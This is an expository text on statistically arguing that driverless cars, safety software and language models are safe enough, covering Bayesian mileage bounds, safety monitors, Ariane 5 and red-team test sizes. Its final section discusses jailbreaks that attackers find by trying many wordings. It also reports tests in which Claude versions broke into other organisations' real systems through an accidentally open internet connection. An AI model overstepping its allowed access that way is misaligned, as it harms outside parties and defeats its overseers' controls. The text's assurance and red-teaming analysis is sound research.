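An assessor who starts with a 50% belief that the goal is met needs almost exactly the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. More confidence reduces the required mileage, and less confidence raises it, though slowly. Lowering the prior belief from 10% to 1% increases the mileage by less than half.

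The method is more practical for modest targets. For a farm or factory vehicle, 90% prior confidence that it meets a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile reduces the failure-free driving needed to support a claim of 10⁻³ from about 3,000 miles to about 830.

No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the engineering goal, ε. The assessor has said that the rate is probably no higher than ε, but not how far below it might be. A prior that puts all of the prior confidence θ at exactly ε fits this belief, and it gives rates below ε zero probability whatever the driving record. Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but take many miles, because the claimed rate p is then very close to ε. With 90% prior confidence, CBI needs more miles than the classical method for any claim within about a third of the goal. To support a claim stronger than the goal, the assessor needs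 evidence for a second, stricter belief.

These results assume that every mile carries the same risk and that the miles are independent, and neither is quite true of real driving. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a model in which a machine-learning component's failure probability varies with the situation, and Salako and Zhao found that ignoring even slight correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic. The theorem also assumes that the car doesn't change. Waymo's record covers many software versions and includes two fatal crashes, so the 69 million figure doesn't apply directly to it.

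### The cost of a death

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a death and has just reached 95% confidence when one occurs. It finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue. Under the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, it must now drive about 1.49 billion more miles, for a total of 1.56 billion, to make the same claim.

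The increase is so large because the least favourable prior now puts the assessor's 90% probability at the best achievable rate, 10⁻¹⁵, instead of at the goal. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the car is good. The company then needs a great many safe miles to counter the alternative hypothesis that the car is slightly worse than a human driver.

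Zhao and colleagues give examples for two stricter claims and compare the results with those from a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. Each claim has 95% confidence, and the CBI column assumes 90% prior confidence in the goal.

| Claimed limit, deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths seen | Miles needed with a uniform prior | Miles needed with CBI |
|---|---|---|---|
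| 1.09 (the human rate) | 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 0.412 | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.872 | 43 | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |

The last row shows how conservative the method can be. A fleet with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles would have one-twentieth of the human death rate, yet the method would allow it to claim only a 20% improvement. The calculation still allows for a good car having a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which nobody would believe of a fleet with 43 deaths. Zhao and colleagues defend the result as being in the interest of public safety, because it avoids hidden optimism. But a regulator who turned down such a fleet would leave people with human drivers, whose death rate is twenty times as high.

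If the assessor could show that no car's death rate can be below 10⁻¹² per mile, the total needed after one death would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. If the assessor sets no lower limit, no mileage is enough after a death, because the worst case then includes a perfect car, which a single death rules out.

### How many more demands after a failure

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports similar behaviour for a different claim, that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. The paper calculates the lowest probability that this claim is true, given the system's past successes and failures and whatever the assessor can say about its failure probability.

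To measure the effect of the prior's shape, they began with the uniform prior and kept only what it implies at two points. The lower point was always 10⁻⁶, and they tried 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ for the upper one. The table gives the total number of demands needed for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly.

| Failures seen | Full uniform prior | CBI, across the three upper points |
|---|---|---|
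| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 to 256,362 |

If there are no failures, an assessor who trusts the whole uniform prior needs about a tenth as many demands as one who trusts it at only two points. Most of the apparent evidence therefore comes from the rest of the prior's shape. These beliefs are also very weak, since under a uniform prior there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the system's probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor with good evidence about the design could state stronger beliefs and so need fewer demands.

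After a failure, some beliefs cannot support the claim however long the system runs. In this example, that happens whenever the upper point is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If it were 10⁻³, the guaranteed chance of handling the next 46 demands could never exceed 95.5%, because in the worst case the true failure probability could still be 10⁻³. If the assessor has stated a belief about only one point, the guaranteed chance after any failure is zero, even if the system has handled a million demands correctly. Salako and Muhammad argue that this isn't excessive caution, because the assessor's stated belief doesn't rule out a very unreliable system.

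A prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving 46 demands isn't the one that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an optimistic result. An assessor therefore can't calculate a single "safe" prior and use it throughout a safety argument.

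### The probability of perfection

A system with a low probability of failure per demand can still be likely to fail at least once over a long life. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) considers a protection system that must handle every demand in its lifetime. To be 99% sure of surviving 100 demands, the system needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand. For 10,000 demands it needs about 10⁻⁶, which takes a hundred times as much testing to show.

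The alternative is to argue that the software might contain no faults. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) calls software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Such software is possible if its task is simple enough, though nobody can be certain that a given program is perfect. If an assessor is 99% confident that a program is perfect, the chance that it will have no failures is at least 99%, however many demands it handles.

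The assessor can combine this belief with a test. Let P be the prior probability of perfection, and suppose that an imperfect system fails on each demand with probability q. After t demands without a failure, the chance of surviving another u is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ⁺ᵘ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes this chance lowest. That value lies between the extremes, because with a high q the system would probably have failed already, and with a tiny q it would probably survive the future demands too. Their formula gives these guaranteed chances of failure-free operation when the number of past demands is large.

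| Prior probability of perfection | One-tenth as many demands again | As many again | Ten times as many | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The first row is close to what Littlewood and Strigini obtained by starting from ignorance, where a system had an even chance of repeating its failure-free record. A stronger belief in perfection helps most over long periods. A uniform prior would again mislead. If the assessor gives perfection a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over all failure probabilities, 1,000 successes appear to give a 99.95% chance of another 1,000, whereas the guaranteed chance is 83%.

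Software that is probably free of catastrophic faults can still be too risky to use. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults and, if it has any, a 1% chance of failing catastrophically on each flight. The first flight would then carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, which no regulator would accept. The manufacturer therefore also needs evidence that the software would seldom fail even if it were faulty, although this evidence need not show a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹.

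One failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system is not perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage. If a supposedly faultless product fails because of its design, engineers normally withdraw it, find the fault and start a new argument for the repaired version.

Few neural networks could support such a claim. A camera network usually makes mistakes on its test data, and each mistake that could endanger someone is a counterexample. Even if the network passed every test, nobody could check it against a complete definition of a pedestrian. Networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, are possible exceptions because a proof might cover their entire input range.

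### A simple monitor around a complex network

A developer can instead claim probable perfection for a separate safety monitor, a program that watches the network and brings the machine to a safe state if something goes wrong. The monitor's task can be much simpler than the network's and may not require machine learning, so engineers can specify and verify the monitor by conventional methods.

Zhao and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a result by Littlewood and Rushby for two systems, either of which can prevent an accident alone. If A is a complex system and B is a simple one that may be perfect, then

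chance that both fail on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

Suppose a neural network fails dangerously on one demand in 10,000 and its monitor has a 99% chance of being perfect. The probability that the combined system fails dangerously on a demand is then at most one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the network's failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, while showing one in a million by testing the whole system would take about 3 million.

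The multiplication is valid here because a program's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, whereas two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same hard demands. The formula is also cautious, since it assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the network does.

An assessor doesn't know either number exactly, so they must add their doubts about the two. Suppose they are 95% confident that the network's probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴, and 95% confident that the monitor's chance of imperfection is at most 1%. The two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so the assessor can claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ for the network and monitor together, with at least 90% confidence.

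The argument is harder to apply to cars than to reactors. A reactor has an obvious safe state, while a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. The monitor also has to detect the danger. If it relies on the network's list of nearby objects, it can't react to a pedestrian the network missed. A separate radar with a fixed braking rule wouldn't depend on that list, but radar also misses some objects.

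Perfection must also mean that the software meets the real safety requirements. Proving that it matches a written specification is not enough, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed, so the monitor's specification needs as much scrutiny as its code.

### Does the argument just move to the prior?

In the driving example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver and ends up 95% confident that it is at least as safe. The 69 million miles only roughly double the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. If the evidence had justified only 50% prior confidence, the same miles would leave the assessor 68% confident. CBI guarantees that the conclusion is no more optimistic than the stated beliefs allow, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are reasonable.

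The objection is correct that most of the confidence comes from the prior. CBI is still useful because it reduces the prior to a few numbers that a regulator can challenge one at a time. For example, the regulator could ask why θ is 90% and see how much more driving the company would need if it were 50%. This is harder with an ordinary prior, where the same choice is implicit in the shape of a curve.

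The developer's track record could supply θ, through Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a development method that has succeeded in all n previous projects. The rule starts with every possible success rate s equally likely, so the n successes give each rate a weight proportional to sⁿ. The chance that the next project succeeds is then

∫ sⁿ⁺¹ ds / ∫ sⁿ ds = (n + 1)/(n + 2), integrating from 0 to 1

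Eight successes in a row give a 90% probability that the next product will meet the goal, but reaching 99% takes 98. An earlier product counts as a success only if it met the goal itself. Showing with 95% confidence that one earlier fleet was 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Eight fleets would need 220 billion miles, and this would only reduce the next fleet's requirement from about 275 million miles to 69 million. A track record can therefore support a modest goal, but not one this strict.

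The rule also relies on a uniform prior for the method's success rate. Zhao and colleagues' 2018 paper replaces it with the worst prior consistent with an assessor's limited beliefs. Past successes have no effect if the assessor states only one belief about the method's chance of producing a perfect product, but they have some effect if the assessor states two. In the paper's simple example, the assessor starts out 95% confident that the method produces perfect software at least 90% of the time, and any imperfect product fails on one demand in 1,000.

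| Earlier products | Failure-free demands for each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Under the example's assumptions, each product is almost certainly perfect after 10,000 successes, so another 990,000 add nothing. More products help a great deal, but few companies have built 50 similar safety systems. The products must also be similar enough to count, which is doubtful for neural networks if each one has a new architecture, new data and a new task.

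Verification records are another possible source of prior confidence. If similar programs have contained an average of two faults before verification, and verification finds 95% of faults, the average number left is 0.1. If the faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is about 90%. This could work for a simple monitor, because engineers can inspect its code for individual faults, but a neural network has no comparable list of faults to count.

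A third possible source of prior belief is the rate of disengagements in road tests, when a human safety driver takes over from the car or the car hands over control. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and their rate usually falls as the technology improves. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn against treating this trend as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or miss real dangers, and they may become less alert as the car improves. The latest update may also have made the car worse, which the trend won't show until further failures occur. A forecast from the trend could still supply a prior if past predictions made with very high confidence had proved right, but researchers have rarely checked this.

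Salako and Muhammad consider it an open question how best to turn varied evidence into a few prior probabilities. One option they suggest is to let assessors give a range instead of a single number. If the evidence about a driverless car supports a prior confidence of somewhere between 50% and 90%, the cautious choice is 50%. The company must then drive 273 million miles without a death, only about 2 million fewer than the 275 million it would have needed with no prior.

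## Claims from past service, and what a change of version does to them

A fleet that drives 273 million miles without a death will almost certainly have changed its software along the way. Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before driverless cars, because they like to reuse components with a good record. Safety standards let them argue that such a component is "proven in use", but few service records for software meet the conditions.

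### The rules and the arithmetic

Annex D in part 7 of the electronics standard IEC 61508 gives "initial guidelines" for judging existing software by its operating experience, using the same statistics that apply to failure-free tests. Ladkin and Littlewood found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to write a replacement. A separate project, IEC/TS 61508-3-1, was meant to define when software counts as proven in use, and its proposed requirements refer to Annex D.

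For cars, part 8 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2011), includes the proven-in-use argument among its requirements. A later part (ISO, 2012) gives a worked example that covers the definition of the component, an analysis of changes, and target values.

Safety integrity level 1, the lowest in IEC 61508, allows a continuously running function at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence requires about 460,000 hours (4.6/10⁻⁵) of operation without a dangerous failure. One machine would take 53 years to accumulate those hours, and a hundred machines would take about six months. Level 3 requires 46 million hours and level 4 requires 460 million.

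A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, rounds the first figure to nearly 500,000 hours. It describes the result as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. That is too strong, because the record supports only a claim about the failure rate, and a program that fails at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

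The calculation holds only under four conditions:

- The component must be the same version throughout the record and in its future use.
- The future inputs must follow the same distribution as the past ones.
- The operator must have detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure masked.
- The count of operating hours must be reliable.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A manufacturer with 1,000 controllers in service might assume that they run day and night, and claim 8.8 million hours of operation a year. If customers switch them on for only eight hours a day, the true total is 2.9 million hours, and the bound on the failure rate is three times as high.

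According to the chapter, slightly lowering the confidence claimed does not make up for even a small departure from these conditions, because software has many points at which its behaviour switches abruptly. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a maintenance mode, activated by a particular combination of inputs, in which a program displays its internal data and stops performing its critical function. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it seems irrelevant to normal use. If a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there, even though the inputs match the record in every other respect.

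### A hundred million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client wants to run level 3 software on a real-time operating system, one designed to respond within fixed time limits. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. This is more than twice the 46 million hours required and gives a 99% bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

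They argue that the assessor should not accept this calculation as it stands. Since one input to an operating system is a whole session, from start-up to shutdown, the client must show that future sessions will follow the same distribution as past ones. The logs also record clock times, which never recur, so the client would first have to convert them to relative times.

Some systems don't start each run in the same state. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator, so its runs are not strictly independent trials.

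A service record can support claims about new inputs if past and future inputs come from the same distribution, just as an opinion poll can predict the votes of people it never interviewed if it sampled fairly from the whole electorate. Ladkin and Littlewood's stricter condition, that future inputs must be exactly those in the logs, isn't statistically necessary. But the client still has to show that the distributions are the same, and a large number of hours in service is no evidence of that.

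### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures orientation and movement, was almost the same as Ariane 4's, including the software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single conversion in that software.

The program tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which was much higher early in Ariane 5's flight than in Ariane 4's. The number was too large, so the software reported an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had already failed in the same way, less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to their limit.

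In the formula p = Σ Q(x) r(x), the software's response to each input, r(x), was the same on both rockets, but the operational profile, Q(x), changed. Ariane 5's trajectory was certain to produce inputs that Ariane 4's did not. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have narrowed the confidence bound for Ariane 4 without revealing anything about this fault.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The faulty calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running because of a requirement for earlier Ariane rockets, and the Board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

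The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the fault, which the unit's past service had not revealed.

### A retrained network, or a new city

When a driverless car moves to a new city with its neural network unchanged, the network receives different inputs, as Ariane 5's guidance software did. Retraining changes the network itself, even if the car stays in the same city and its inputs are much the same. The proven-in-use argument fails in both cases, and a growing company will often make both changes at once.

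Checking the effect of a change is also harder for a network than it was for Ariane. The rocket's engineers could list the variables at risk, even though they misjudged three of them. A network's weights contain no such list of assumptions about the previous city. A network also usually produces no error message when it misses a pedestrian, so recording every failure requires someone to work out afterwards what it should have done.

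Salako and Muhammad describe the records this would take. For each decision, the log would hold the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. Analysts would then judge the decision by a rule fixed in advance, without relying on the network's own score. An American trial of connected vehicles set a precedent by recording sensor data ten times a second, along with video for analysts to review. With such logs, an assessor could separate the record of each version, which is not possible with Waymo's pooled mileage.

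Throwing away the old record after every change also seems wrong. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini imagines a car with a long accident-free record that receives an upgrade intended to make it safer. He finds it crazy to treat the upgraded car as new, but asks how much the old record proves.

Standards in several industries require a changed system to be no worse than the existing one, such as "substantial equivalence" for American medical devices. But *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) points out that these rules don't specify how much weight the old evidence should get. In practice, assessors tend to count all of it or none.

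### How much of the old record survives

In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to this problem. Their theorem applies to a new version of a car and to the same car in a new city. The assessor again states a confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal ε, and also states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse.

The least favourable prior now has three possibilities. Let p be the claimed limit on the death rate, a the miles the old version has driven without a death, and b the miles the new version has driven. Each possibility is weighted by its prior probability times the chance of the observed record.

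| Possibility | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both versions only just meet the goal | (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ |
| Both are slightly worse than the claimed limit | (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ |
| The old version is almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than the limit | about (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ |

Confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. Miles driven by the old version can be evidence against the second possibility, but not against the third, in which the old version was excellent and the update spoiled it.

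Zhao and colleagues used the same example as before. The assessor is 90% confident that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as human drivers. They calculated the mileage needed for beliefs of 100%, 99% and 80%, given 69 million miles on the old version. For the 80% belief, it was around 170 million miles. The table uses their formula throughout.

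| Belief that the new version is no worse | New miles needed if the old version has no record | New miles needed if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | None |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 73 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |
| 50% | 310 million | 303 million |

If an assessor is 99% sure that the update did no harm, the old version's 69 million miles reduce the new driving needed by 60 million miles, compared with only 17 million if the assessor is 80% sure. At 80%, the new version would still need about 161 million miles even with the most helpful possible record for the old one. In this example, the old record can be enough by itself only if the assessor is more than about 96% sure. At 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero whatever the mileage.

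A very long safe record for the old version eventually makes matters worse, because it favours the old version having been almost perfect over its having been merely good. This makes the third possibility more likely and the first less likely.

In the 80% row, the new version needs 177 million miles, even though the old one needed only 69 million from scratch. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in the old version's design but knows the new one only by comparison. If simulation and verification results also apply to the new version, the assessor can state a direct belief about it.

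Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include both kinds of belief. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less. Their method assumes that the car doesn't change, and they leave software updates for future work.

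The argument depends on how well the assessor can justify φ. A fall in adverse scenarios is good evidence only if the list of scenarios includes the situations that the network handles badly. Summer, for example, has less rain but may have more cyclists. The Ariane engineers also had reasons for thinking that their unprotected variables were safe, but one of those variables overflowed.

For a software update, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulator tests before release, libraries of regression tests (which repeat earlier cases to check that they still work), and verification that retraining has respected safety constraints. A company could also point to its earlier updates. If 23 updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would support a 96% belief that the next will be no worse either. But the company would have to know that none of the 23 had raised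 the death rate, and mileage can't establish that even for one update.

Frequent updates also limit what road evidence can show. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every two months gives each version about 35 million miles. Starting from the 69 million miles in the table, the company would need to be 98% sure that the update was no worse, and would reach its 95% confidence just as the next version arrived.

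### Why a falling take-over rate is not enough

Take-overs by human safety drivers are frequent enough for statistical forecasts. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's take-over data. They found that correcting for the models' past errors could improve the forecasts. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

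How often the driver takes over depends on the driver as well as the car. Suppose the car gets into a dangerous situation once every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these situations. After a year of updates, the car gets into one every 5,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only 90%. The driver then misses one every 50,000 miles, compared with one every 100,000 miles before the updates.

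| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations per million miles | 1,000 | 200 |
| Take-overs per million miles | 990 | 180 |
| Dangerous situations that the driver misses, per million miles | 10 | 20 |

Take-overs have fallen by more than 80%, while the situations that nobody catches have doubled. The car in this example has improved, but the combination of car and driver has become more dangerous. The published take-over rate could also fall because a company told its drivers to intervene less, and Zhao and colleagues warn that judging cars by this rate would reward companies for doing so.

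Even a perfect count of past dangerous situations would not show whether the latest update had made the car worse. To rely on the trend, a company would need evidence that every update reduces dangerous failures. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet devised an argument that would show this, and that it may be infeasible.

### Earning confidence in small steps

Most companies start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much expansion a safe record can justify. They considered how likely the fleet is to avoid any mishap for a limited further period, rather than the failure rate over the vehicle's whole life.

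The calculation uses the CBI result for software that may be perfect. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and it has operated for some time without a mishap, there is at least a 94% chance that it will operate without a mishap for five times as long again. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future mishap-free operation that can be predicted at a chosen level of confidence. The table gives the prior confidence needed for different horizons.

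| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

The prior confidence can be much lower than the confidence it supports when the step is short, but the two are almost equal when the step is long, because the record then adds very little.

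The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. With a multiple of five, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months can run for another ten. If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the past total then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one safe year justifies only about another year and a half.

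In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops to ten months when the company starts adding vehicles. If it instead adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

These industrial vehicles suit the method because they do simple, well-understood tasks in controlled places, where a safety monitor could plausibly be perfect. For cars on public roads, the assessor can at best believe that the mishap rate is below some small bound. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, 80% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre supports a 90% chance of no mishap during future driving three times as long as the past driving. A company could then run one test car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months,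 it could run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

The approximation behind this example holds only for about the first 100 car-months. A large fleet will eventually have a mishap even if it is acceptably safe, and in this model one mishap reduces confidence to zero. The model also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, so for consumer cars it applies only between upgrades. After an upgrade, the old record counts in full only if the company can show convincingly that the new version is no worse.

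Within these limits, the guarantee is sound if the prior belief is sound. That belief may be wrong, as *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) stresses with the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. The first vehicles depend entirely on the prior belief because they have no service record.

The chance of any mishap during a pilot can also be low even when the risk per mile is high. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its car will practically never kill anyone, but in the other 10% of cases the car kills one person per million miles. A pilot of 100,000 miles then has about a 1% chance of a death. Human drivers would have a chance of about 0.1% over the same distance, so each pilot mile is about nine times as dangerous as a human-driven one. If nobody dies during the pilot, the chance that the car is dangerous falls only from 10%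 to 9%. The chance of a death in the next 500,000 miles is then 3.6%, which is still within the 6% that the method allows.

Passengers may have accepted this risk, but pedestrians and other drivers haven't. People who meet the car later benefit most from the evidence. A safety driver would reduce the danger during the pilot, but the record would then partly reflect the driver's skill.

The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects to the approach on these grounds, arguing that it exposes road users to undue risk even when the software is "probably perfect". It proposes building confidence in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe, instead of relying on accident-free mileage. The talk makes the same objection to phased updates. The first cars to receive an update test it on public roads, and the people around them bear the risk if the company wrongly believed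 the new version was no worse.

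## Measuring and forecasting rare failures of language models

A driverless fleet takes years to build up a useful record. A popular language model may handle billions of requests a day, while a test before release may cover only thousands, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but at a billion requests a day it would occur about a thousand times daily. Evidence about rare failures therefore accumulates quickly, but mostly after release, when people are already exposed to them.

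Many requests also come from people who want the model to fail. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can try a hundred wordings and keep the one that works, called a jailbreak, whereas snow falls regardless of a pedestrian detector's weaknesses. In the formula p = Σ Q(x) r(x), this search shifts the operational profile Q(x) towards the inputs with the highest chance of failure, r(x). Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, thousands of others can use it, so an extremely rare failure may become common within a month.

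For such attackers, hours of effort are a better unit of exposure than requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed several hours to find a jailbreak that worked generally on a newer model, compared with minutes for the previous generation. That was about a 40-fold improvement, but every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

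The choice of exposure matters for accidental failures too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which versions of Claude, the company's language model, broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But many runs in the larger set gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so the first rate is a better guide to how often it does so when it can.

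### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it cause harm. In the simplest version, testers send a fixed list of requests, or prompts, and count the harmful replies. By the zero-failure bound, if 299 prompts produce no harmful reply, testers can exclude a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight published test sets with this requirement. Seven are large enough, but none has the 2,995 prompts needed to exclude a rate of 0.1%. The largest has 2,100 prompts, but it is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and doesn't measure harmful replies.

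Kaur also calculated how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate, p₁, with an acceptable rate, p₀, which is half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test. For n independent prompts without a harmful reply, the ratio is

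Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 prompts. If the elevated failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, a model with the elevated rate has a 59% chance of showing no failures on the set, compared with 77% for a model with the acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so an assessor who initially saw a 50% chance that the risk was elevated should still see a 44% chance after a test with no failures. Rarer harms require more prompts to change that estimate substantially.

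| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of elevated risk | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful reply do not halve the odds that the model has that rate. At a billion similar requests a day, a model with a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ would give about 14,000 harmful replies daily.

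Kaur's choice to set the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate has little effect on this boundary. If the acceptable rate were zero, the boundary would fall only to 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. The limit of 100,000 prompts is easier to dispute, because models can now write prompts and grade replies automatically. But a million prompts would lower the boundary only tenfold, and only if they were independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 150 independent prompts.

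Developers also need to state what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and found at least one harmful reply for four of the prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts. The report does not give the number of harmful replies, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per reply is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual replies.

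### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If one of the 520 AdvBench prompts draws a harmful reply, the odds that the risk is elevated end up about twice as high as after a clean result, because under Kaur's hypotheses a harmful reply is twice as probable if the risk is elevated. Whether those odds are higher or lower than before the test depends on how common the harm is.

| Elevated harm rate | Odds multiplied by, after no harmful replies | Odds multiplied by, after one harmful reply |
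|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

In the first row, a model with elevated risk would give about five harmful replies, so seeing only one is reassuring. In the last row, a clean result barely changes the odds that the model has elevated risk, while one failure nearly doubles them. The two results carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 1.3 in 1,000.

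One failure has a modest effect here only because the two hypothesized rates are so close. If the elevated rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.001%, one harmful reply in the test would multiply the odds of the elevated rate by about 60, while a test with no harmful replies would cut them by only 40%.

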